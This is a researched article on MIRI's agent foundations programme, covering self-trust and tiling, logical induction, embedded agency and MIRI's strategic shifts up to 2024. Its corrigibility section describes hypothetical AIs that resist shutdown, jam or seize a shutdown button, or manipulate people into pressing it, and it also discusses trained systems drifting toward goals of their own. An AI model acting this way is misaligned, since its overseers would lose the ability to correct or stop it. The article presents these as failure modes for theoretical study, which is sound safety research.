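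It is unclear what an agent with limited computing power should try to prove about its successor. It cannot prove that a successor is the best possible, because it cannot compare all the possible successors. It could accept any successor that meets a fixed standard, but Yudkowsky thought this too weak, since it would allow a poor successor even when a far better one is available. He also thought the rule that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows was underspecified.

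### Do working AIs meet the obstacle?

Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken part in the October 2013 meeting with MIRI, objected that working AI systems do not run into this problem. A program that learns from data constantly changes its own later behaviour, and nobody asks it to prove beforehand that its later conclusions will be true. In a forum debate he sketched ordinary ways to get stable self-modification. In one, the program may replace the function that chooses its actions only if the replacement comes with a proof that it is safe. He granted that this would rule out some changes that are safe but cannot be proved safe, but he did not think the restriction was serious.

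MIRI's side replied that this was the obvious strategy, and the one its research had started from. MIRI was worried because the program cannot prove the safety of a replacement that judges further changes by the same rule, not because a few safe changes would be lost.

But Steinhardt's sketch suggests an easier solution, a fixed checker. If designers wrote into the program that any successor containing the same check is acceptable, the program would never have to prove the check sound. However, it could never improve the check's logic, and it would accept successors because of a built-in rule, not because it had reason to expect good results from them. A commenter on the 2013 announcement, who shared some of the doubts about the paper's model, argued that a sophisticated agent should keep a rule of thumb because it believes the rule works, and should notice when the rule needs a small change.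 That is a good reason to want a better theory of self-trust, but it doesn't show that a system with a fixed check would be unsafe.

The same debate also covered a human mind copied into a computer and able to edit itself. One defender of MIRI's work applied the argument about repeated risk to this example, and saw no way for such a mind to make a billion changes safely without formal proofs for most of them. He added that he would be more inclined to think the Löbian obstacle matters little in practice if someone convinced him that such a mind could make many changes safely by ordinary human reasoning. So the two sides disagreed less about the theorem than about how reliable ordinary careful reasoning is when repeated very often.

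Yudkowsky conceded that working on the Löb problem might not bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI, and that people able to build one might resolve the problem as a side effect of doing something else. He defended the work because the problem was clear enough for a researcher to tell whether an attempt had succeeded. He would have considered the effort fully worthwhile if someone had replied with a list of five key properties that the tiling design lacked.

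He used perfect chess to explain why the unrealistic case should be studied first. A program with unlimited computing power can play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Deep Blue followed lines of play for a limited number of moves and estimated the rest, so the impossible program and the real one had the same structure. The comparison applies to self-modification only if a real AI's reasons for relying on its successor would be an approximate version of a proof.

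The critic who had brought up the Chinese economy thought this unlikely. He argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of AI, and that it would be better to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. The AI systems that researchers have since built do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, which supports the critic's view so far. An AI able to reason carefully about its own successors might still face some version of the problem.

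### What later work has proved

Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates Andrew Critch's 2019 version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited proof search. Roughly, suppose a system can prove that, for every large enough k, a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then the statement does have such a proof once k is large enough. An agent can still confirm its successor's proofs up to a particular length by going through all possible proofs up to that length. But the work grows exponentially with the length, and the agent would end up doing its successor's reasoning itself.

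The theorem can also be useful. Take a program that cooperates with an opponent if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two copies meet, each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's, which looks circular. Critch's version of Löb's theorem shows that both searches succeed, so both copies cooperate.

Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences, and that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. James Payor's forum post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) shows that a program that accepts successors it can prove safe cannot prove itself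 safe, then adjusts the acceptance rule to restore the program's trust in itself.

The most direct continuation of the 2013 paper is *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). It proves tiling theorems for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value, a kind of agent the 2013 paper barely covered. Abram Demski, for years a member of MIRI's agent foundations team, drafted the paper in 2024, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

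Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding what to do in every situation. The proof that this version tiles is short. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built. Rewriting itself then does no better than behaving from the start as the rewritten agent would, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because one huge calculation settles everything and no agent ever has to rely on another.

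In the other version, the agent makes one choice at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It wins $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too. An agent stuck in this way would have a good reason to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem has to assume that such coordination failures don't happen.

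Their main theorem does this and still obeys the Vingean principle. The agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision rule, without knowing what they will be, and concludes that no rewrite is strictly better than leaving the rule alone. One of the theorem's five assumptions is that the agent knows in advance exactly how good its later choice will be, or overestimates it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also has to reason about its own probabilities. The reflection principle of 2013 could make sense of that, but there is no workable way to compute it. They present all their results as sketches.

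Yudkowsky wanted proof because he worried about long series of rewrites, any one of which might go wrong by accident. Two of the restrictions leave this risk out. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not force any further rewrite, and every rewrite is assumed to work as intended. So although the theorem shows that under its assumptions an agent has no motive to change how it decides, it does not show that an agent that changes itself to become faster or cleverer will avoid mistakes.

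A realistic theorem would cover agents that cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs. Demski started from logical induction, MIRI's theory of reasonable beliefs for such agents. His research plan, *Seeking Collaborators*, mentions a limited tiling result by his colleague Sam Eisenstat that builds on this theory. Under restrictive conditions, the agent eventually comes to trust its own decisions over those of any efficiently computable alternative, but only for a fixed number of steps ahead. Demski and his colleagues have listed conditions that they conjecture would be enough for a broader result.

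An unsigned and apparently unreviewed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices, and argues that an agent wrong by a small amount could gain at most about that much by rewriting itself. It also argues that the average error shrinks to zero if the agent learns from repeated experience. Demski was more cautious about the field in 2026. On MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a training programme in AI safety research, he wrote that any safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that "there are still fundamental unknowns about how to put such an argument together", above all about how one agent can trust another.

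## What else did agent foundations research try to solve, and how far did it get?

MIRI's theorists worked on several problems besides tiling. According to *MIRI's Approach*, which explains the institute's method, they looked for problems they could not solve even in a far simpler setting, such as one with a great deal of computing power and a very simple goal. They then chose the ones that few other people were studying and where they could do productive mathematics right away.

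### An AI that lets people switch it off

Yudkowsky wanted an AI's goals to stay fixed, but this is dangerous if the goals contain a mistake. The AI will then resist correction for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It will also avoid being switched off, since it could then do little for its goals. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would just take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would change if the AI were somehow indifferent to the explosion.

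Four years later MIRI announced a new problem area in Friendly AI research under the name corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the simplest case, an AI with a shutdown button. The colleagues were Yudkowsky and Armstrong. They wanted a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, such that an AI maximising its expected score would meet five requirements:

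- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other machines and successors only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues thought two obvious remedies would fail. Designers could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, but the AI would still gain by getting its way and would search for methods the penalties did not cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Designers could also make the AI uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people, but if the designers had made a mistake in how it should learn, it would resist correction. For example, an AI meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction might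 study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

Suppose instead that the AI has two scores, one for work and one for shutting down, and that pressing the button switches it from the first to the second. A day's work is worth 10 points, a clean shutdown is worth 2, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button, so the AI can expect 6 points on average. If it can jam the button by giving up 1 point of work, it gets 9 for certain, so it jams the button. If a clean shutdown is worth 20 points instead, the AI can expect 15 on average, but it gets 20 by provoking someone into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues pointed out that such an AI might do harm on purpose to get itself switched off.

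The two scores have to balance, and they have to stay balanced as the AI's prospects change. Utility indifference, Armstrong's technique, does this by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

Score if someone presses = shutdown score + expected work score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone presses

In the example, a clean shutdown now scores 2 + 10 − 2 = 10, the same as a day's work. Jamming the button would leave the AI with 9 points in either case, so it leaves the button alone. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and does not affect which final action is best. *Utility indifference*, on Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, describes the same device as a switch between any two goals, with shutdown as one case.

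A side effect of the correction is that the AI behaves exactly as if it were sure nobody would press the button, until it learns whether someone has. Soares and colleagues showed this with an AI that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The figures below are illustrative. Software that obeys the shutdown button takes slightly more effort to write, counted here as 1 point of work.

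| Software | Work score if nobody presses | Shutdown score before correction | Correction | Score if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 50 | +49 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The AI chooses the software that ignores the shutdown button. The correction makes up for the shutdown however bad it would be, so the AI will not accept even the smallest loss to keep its machines under control. This violates the requirement that anything the AI builds should obey the button.

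The ban on causing a shutdown also fails. Suppose the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives the AI the same 10 when the arm presses, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, if an arm already presses the button on heads, the AI removes it, which breaks the ban on preventing a shutdown. Soares and colleagues feared that an AI unable to reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that people would press it.

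*Corrigibility* suggests that a better way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might solve the coin problem. It treats the machinery problem as harder, because compensating the AI for a shutdown is the core of the technique. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but the AI then acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles. *Corrigibility* therefore ends without a solution. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising an expected score and need no unusual assumptions about the button, so the difficulty is likely to affect any AI that actually maximises a single score.

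It is also unclear what the requirements should mean in practice. An AI that has to preserve the button above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. One answer is to rank obedience above work, so that no amount of work can outweigh it. Theorists have since proved that such a ranking can tolerate some error in the AI's estimates. They have also proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay correctable after someone has tampered with it, although an auditor can settle the question for a limited number of steps. Shutting down is also hard to define. If the AI is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building would require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

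*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes an AI whose aim is to be shut down. If the AI escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button, so a dangerous new ability would lead to a shutdown instead of harm. The paper acknowledges the 2015 objection that such an AI would have reason to manipulate people into switching it off, but argues that the problem is not so serious. This argument is fairly strong if the AI can press the button more easily than it can frighten someone else into pressing it.

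### Reasoning about unfinished mathematics

An AI that assesses a successor's code, or any long program, has to judge claims that it has not had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing the calculation.

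*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using an imaginary stock market. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and its price for a share is its probability for the statement, so a price of 30 cents means 30%. Meanwhile, a theorem-proving program slowly produces proofs. Traders watch the prices and buy or sell according to fixed strategies, which must be efficient, meaning roughly that their computing time does not grow explosively as the days pass.

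A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. If a share in some claim costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 40, a trader who buys both pays 70 cents and will collect a dollar, even without knowing what the claim is about. To avoid losing money this way again and again, the reasoner has to move the sum of the two prices toward a dollar. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends the argument to any pattern that an efficient method can detect. The prices must eventually reflect the pattern, because otherwise a trader could use it to exploit the market.

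Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to build such a reasoner. They combine all efficient traders into one trading firm, giving each a limited budget and admitting more of them every day. Each day the reasoner searches for prices at which the firm's trades would make at most a small amount, half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2 and so on. The firm's total winnings therefore stay below $1, and if the firm cannot exploit the market, neither can any trader in it. Such prices always exist because a small change in price is allowed to cause only a small change in what the traders buy.

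"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. Its algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed. For example, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method predicts those digits. For a sentence that means "on day n my price will be below 80 cents", the price on day n gets closer to 80 cents as n grows, and no trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

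The theorem on self-trust matters most for self-modification. Very roughly, it states:

P<sub>now</sub>(φ, given that P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of a statement φ, then under that supposition it is already at least about 95% sure of φ. It expects its later self to change its mind for good reasons. The theorem holds in the long run, for whole series of statements, and it blurs the threshold slightly to avoid paradoxes. The simplest form of the 2013 reflection principle failed at a sharp threshold, and the principle's proof gave no way to compute the probabilities. Logical induction overcame both difficulties, which makes it the programme's strongest result. But the theorem covers beliefs and not actions, so it does not settle whether an agent should approve a successor. Demski has since pursued tiling research that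 starts from that gap.

Nobody could usefully run the algorithm. Every day it has to consider a longer list of traders and search blindly through possible sets of prices. Its good properties emerge only eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute, for every provable statement, a day by which a logical inductor will be nearly certain of it. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible. Nor can anyone direct the algorithm to a question that matters for a decision, because it does not choose what to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", and compared them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but resembles useful methods for combining many predictors. They suggested trying a small version with simple traders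 in a limited field, and left open whether it would work.

### Making diamonds with unlimited computing power

Logical induction concerns what to believe. Giving an AI a goal about the physical world is a different problem, which MIRI's researchers isolated by choosing a deliberately dull goal. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program, with unlimited computing power allowed, that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on a powerful enough physical computer. Diamond is easy to define, at least at first sight. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures it by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

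Nobody knows how to write this program. A designer might reward an AI whenever its cameras show diamonds, but the AI could then earn the same reward by putting a picture of diamonds in front of the cameras. So the goal has to refer to the world, which means referring to something in the AI's model of the world, and that model will change as the AI learns.

*Ontology identification*, a forum article on the same subject, describes an AI that explains everything it sees with the physics of 1900, in which atoms are the smallest particles. Its goal is defined by a count of certain atoms in its model. In our universe atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of its theories is right. The theory that best fits its observations may contain no carbon atoms where our diamonds are, and the AI might then pursue some other feature of its model that satisfies the definition. If its makers let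 it adopt better physics, someone must specify which arrangement of protons and electrons counts as a carbon atom, and the makers cannot do this in advance for physics they have not discovered.

Arbital lists further difficulties. The computer is part of the world it is trying to predict, and the AI may meet other agents able to predict it. Even a simplified version, with the computer outside the universe and no other agents, remains unsolved. The example therefore separates two difficulties that people easily confuse. Human values are complicated, and even a goal without that complexity is hard to give to an AI.

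A problem that remains even with unlimited computing power may not be a deep one, because removing a constraint can make things harder. An AI with unlimited computing power can find every flaw in the definition of diamond, whereas a limited one that has learned from many examples may recognise diamonds about as well as a jeweller does. That would be enough for many purposes, but it would give no assurance about an AI that later became far more capable.

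In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, two independent researchers, published a partial answer to how one mind's concepts could carry over to another. Their result concerns quantities like the temperature of a bath. You can measure it from any cupful, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about one cupful from another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if two agents predict an environment equally well, a quantity with both these features in one agent's model can be recovered from the other's. The requirement of equal prediction is a serious limit, because a superintelligence would predict better than its makers. Sam Eisenstat, a former member of MIRI's team, proposed a related theory of concepts the same year.

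### An agent inside its own world

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant connected these problems in an illustrated series called *Embedded Agency*. The usual theory of rational choice treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees its pictures and presses buttons. The player can be larger than the game, can imagine everything that might happen in it, and never has to worry that it will alter their brain. An AI in the real world is more like a character inside the game, made of the same material as everything else there.

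Demski and Garrabrant divided the resulting difficulties into four groups. An agent inside the world has no clean boundary separating it from the world, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it chose differently. It is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it, so it needs something like logical induction and a way to keep its goal tied to its model as the model changes. It may build or become something more intelligent than itself, which raises the problems of tiling and corrigibility. It also consists of parts, one of which might start pursuing its own aim. The series showed that MIRI's apparently separate puzzles came from one false assumption, that the agent stands outside its world, but it offered no new solution.

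Two frameworks published in 2020 tried to drop parts of that assumption, and MIRI (2020) named them its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames let the modeler choose where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each thing the environment might do, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. The same ship can appear in one table with the captain as the agent and in another with the whole crew as the agent. This let Garrabrant define exactly when one agent is part of another.

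Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for reasoners whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. Such a reasoner can consider a set of probabilities and choose the action whose worst expected result is best. For example, a farmer might know only that the chance of a wet year is between 30% and 70%. Wheat earns 12 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while barley earns 5 in either. A farmer who assumes 50% expects 6 from wheat and plants it. A farmer who considers the whole range sees that the expected earnings from wheat could be as low as 3.6, and plants barley. Kosoy hoped this approach would open many problems to learning theory, the mathematics of how quickly a learner can come to do well. Both frameworks are languages for stating problems about agents, not designs for a safe AI.

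Decision theory, which asks what makes a choice rational, had the longest history of these subjects and produced perhaps the least agreement. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave the second box behind. Under causal decision theory, a standard account, you should take both boxes because your choice cannot change what is already inside, but people who follow it nearly always end up with $1,000. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which you choose as if you were settling the output of the calculation that you and the predictor both carry out, so you leave the $1,000 and get the million. But to apply the theory, an agent has to consider what would follow if a calculation gave a result it does not actually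 give. In logic everything follows from a falsehood, so if an agent offered $5 or $10 somehow proves it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and it therefore takes the $5. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical inductors would handle such impossible suppositions sensibly but could not guarantee it, and the problem remains open.

### What counted as progress

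By 2018 MIRI called the aim of this research "deconfusion". Soares explained the term that year with the example of infinity. Before mathematicians had good concepts for infinity, even the best of them could not think about it without falling into nonsense, and afterwards a student could. He hoped to do the same for questions about minds and goals. MIRI was not working towards a theorem that some particular AI is safe. The logical induction paper gives the practical reason for seeking this kind of understanding. Real systems will rely on rough methods, and Garrabrant and colleagues expected engineers to make them reliable more easily if they could relate them to an ideal method known to behave well.

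By this standard a failure can count as progress. *Corrigibility* found no acceptable shutdown button, but it showed that balancing two scores removes the AI's incentive to keep the button working. However, it is hard to tell from outside whether anyone has become less confused, or whether the new concepts are the ones that a builder of AI will need. Solomonoff's theory is related to some practical methods, but MIRI's idealized results have mostly not been turned into working ones.

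Demski kept to this aim after MIRI closed the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) he wrote that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still what held AI safety back. He planned to continue with tiling to find when AI systems would want to preserve safety properties and when people could justifiably trust an AI. His 2025 paper on trust came out of this plan. He also wanted to work more openly, because he thought research goes more slowly in secret, without outside criticism.

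Of these problems, only reasoning about mathematical claims that have not been settled has something close to a solution, and that solution assumes an ideal reasoner with no time limit. In simple cases, utility indifference produces an AI that shuts down on command and does not spend resources to interfere with the button, but it fails in cases involving successor AIs or gambles. The shutdown, diamond and impossible-supposition problems are now precise enough for a researcher to see why a proposed answer fails, which was not true when the institute began.

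None of these results applies directly to a trained neural network. The shutdown theorems are about an agent that maximises a score its designers have written down. The theorems on logical induction cover any reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, but ordinary training does not ensure that a network meets this condition. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody writes the network's goals or can simply read them off. The network may not maximise any single score, and if it doesn't, the shutdown theorems don't show whether it will resist shutdown or accept it.

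*Embedded Agency* came closest to such systems in discussing parts that develop aims of their own. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. Training might likewise select a network for one result and produce a system that seeks another. Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, studied that possibility for machine learning, and in 2020 he compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. That work was separate from the mathematics of ideal agents.

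## What did MIRI give up, when, and for what reasons?

MIRI made three decisions that people often treat as one. In 2017 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to an engineering programme to find an alternative to gradient descent. In December 2020 its leaders lost hope in that programme. In June 2024 the agent foundations team, which had kept working throughout, left the institute.

### A new estimate of the time left

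By 2017 MIRI's senior staff had come to think that general AI might arrive sooner than they had expected. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), more money and talent were going into the field, and several leading groups now named general AI as their goal. The staff also noted that the program AlphaGo had gone in a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best, using fairly general methods and a great deal of computing power but no large new idea. They did not agree on a date, and collectively they still saw a medium to high chance that nobody would have built general AI by 2035.

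MIRI accepted that if time is short, research has to produce results quickly and suit the kind of AI that companies already build. Surprisingly, it then cut back the second agenda it had planned in 2016, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that it did so because the problems looked less tractable than its other work, and that the researchers on the agenda left for other projects. MIRI put its new effort into replacing the basic method of machine learning.

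At least in MIRI's own opinion, agent foundations had not stalled at that point. Each year MIRI rated its public research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), based on the largest result in each area.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, forecast in March | 2017, marked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unsettled mathematics and modelling the world | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
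| Trust in successors | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating designers' mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | No separate mark |
| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 | No separate mark |

MIRI's marks for its own work are weak evidence of the work's quality, but they do show what MIRI believed. Soares forecast limited progress that year, partly because of how many hours he expected researchers to spend on each area. The researchers then did much better than he expected on trust in successors, the area closest to Yudkowsky's original hope. MIRI gave its lowest marks to work on what an AI should want and what happens if its makers get that wrong.

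The theorists had also begun to use probabilistic methods, such as logical induction, instead of provability in decision theory, because most of the recent progress on trust in successors had come from those methods. This change of tools within agent foundations was unrelated to the engineering work.

### Looking for another way to build AI

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the new programme in general terms and withheld the technical details. It grew out of separate ideas of Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner about three years earlier. The main aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Optimisation means searching for something that scores well on a given measure. Gradient descent does this for a huge range of tasks, but the networks it produces are opaque. MIRI wanted an equally widely applicable method that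 people could understand and direct from the start.

Soares did not expect the approach to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost, or to sort pictures of cats any time soon. His team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and built software to test its intuitions about how minds work. He thought making existing systems more robust would not be enough, because a general AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align in practice.

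In the discussion that followed, one reader doubted that any choice of method could avoid this opacity. The reader argued that a program that recognises cats will be very complicated however its makers arrive at it, and suggested breaking the complexity into reusable pieces small enough for a person to think about. Soares did not say whether MIRI was trying anything similar. He acknowledged that many ways of attempting what MIRI was attempting were shallow or doomed, but believed that MIRI's own had a chance.

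The programme was much closer to agent foundations than the word "engineering" suggests. Soares wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work either. Its purpose was still deconfusion, but it used software experiments as well as theorems. While working on it, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised to publish a paper eventually. The practical attraction was that MIRI could now use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had only known how to speed up its research with a rare kind of mathematician.

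MIRI could pay for the new directions without dropping the theory. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% of the 2017 money came in cryptocurrency, including almost $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In its appeal that winter, MIRI (2017) told donors that it would explore the new directions while continuing to work on agent foundations. It only later described 2017 to 2020 as a period in which its primary focus had shifted.

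### Research that stayed inside the institute

In 2017 MIRI decided to keep its exploratory work private until at least the end of the year. In 2018 it extended this policy to most of its research and called it "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety.

The main worry was that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build it sooner. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of an idea that would be safe to publish. It tracks rounding errors by computing an upper and a lower bound for every result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory was his example of a riskier idea. It cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might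 be of either kind, and that it could take years to find out which.

He also thought that secrecy would help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas when they had not yet worked out whether publishing them would be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He also saw little to lose, since hardly anyone outside the institute was using its half-formed ideas. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

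Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), one reader called the policy very bad for building a field of alignment research, though sensible for a group concerned only with its own progress. A doctoral student feared spending years on insights that MIRI already had. Another reader argued for several independent teams, since they would be less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw.

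MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists the policy among the possible reasons for the fundraiser's weak result. Several donors had said that they disagreed with it or could not judge the institute's work without more publications. MIRI did not know how much this mattered compared with other causes, such as the fall in the price of cryptocurrency. A more lasting problem is that outsiders have had very little evidence for judging why the secret programme failed.

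### "Largely failed"

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called progress on the new directions "steady and significant", though much slower than the institute would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019 MIRI again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it reported that progress in 2020 had been limited and that its senior staff had become more pessimistic.

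Soares wrote in that announcement, published by MIRI in December 2020, that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the field was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI had done the work badly, someone else could still try the idea, but a flaw in the theory would count against the idea itself. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

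He was clearer about the deadline. He thought the work was going too slowly for the time left, and that MIRI would do better to give it up and look for projects with a real chance of shaping the first general AI. This judgement depended on the pace of AI development as well as the pace of the research, so someone who expected general AI in fifty years could have looked at the same results and carried on. Two years earlier Soares had thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough of its confusion in time.

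Money had not been the constraint. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017 and about $7.7 million in 2020, its most expensive year between 2019 and 2023, although part of the 2020 figure went on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals in the field and said that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble those proposals.

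Some readers took the announcement to mean that MIRI was abandoning agent foundations. Rob Bensinger explained that the institute was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017, not the projects linked to agent foundations. The misunderstanding arose partly because people used the term in two ways. The person Bensinger was answering used it for any attempt to understand at a basic level what an agent is, which included the engineering programme. MIRI's staff used it for the particular problems on their published agenda, such as logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors.

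Even so, the theorists no longer had the institute's leaders working alongside them. Over the next two years MIRI kept the team at the same size. In 2020 Soares and Yudkowsky would both have said that they spent part of every working day on a technical agenda of their own, but by 2023 neither would have. MIRI staff disputed the conclusion that the institute had given up. They said it did not know what to do, and would put all its resources into a promising idea if one came along. Several ideas seemed to offer a little hope and were worth funding, but none seemed promising enough to organise the institute around.

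### Policy before research

MIRI chose a new direction in 2023 and explained it in its January 2024 strategy update. Its first priority became policy, with the aim of increasing the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was communications, mainly to make such an agreement possible. Research continued as the third priority, but MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless governments first gave the field more time.

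Since 2020, MIRI had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public was also listening. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's site for a week, and Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI called campaigning "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

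Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but thought its strength in the longer run was research. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and to apply its experience in agent foundations to frameworks for safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies, and from building a scientific consensus about the risks, than from winning substantial regulation within one to three years. Her objection was about where a small institute could be most useful, and she did not argue that the theory was about to succeed.

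### The theory team leaves

The agent foundations team fit awkwardly into the new strategy, and in June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it run independently with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. It praised the team for making a real attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges.

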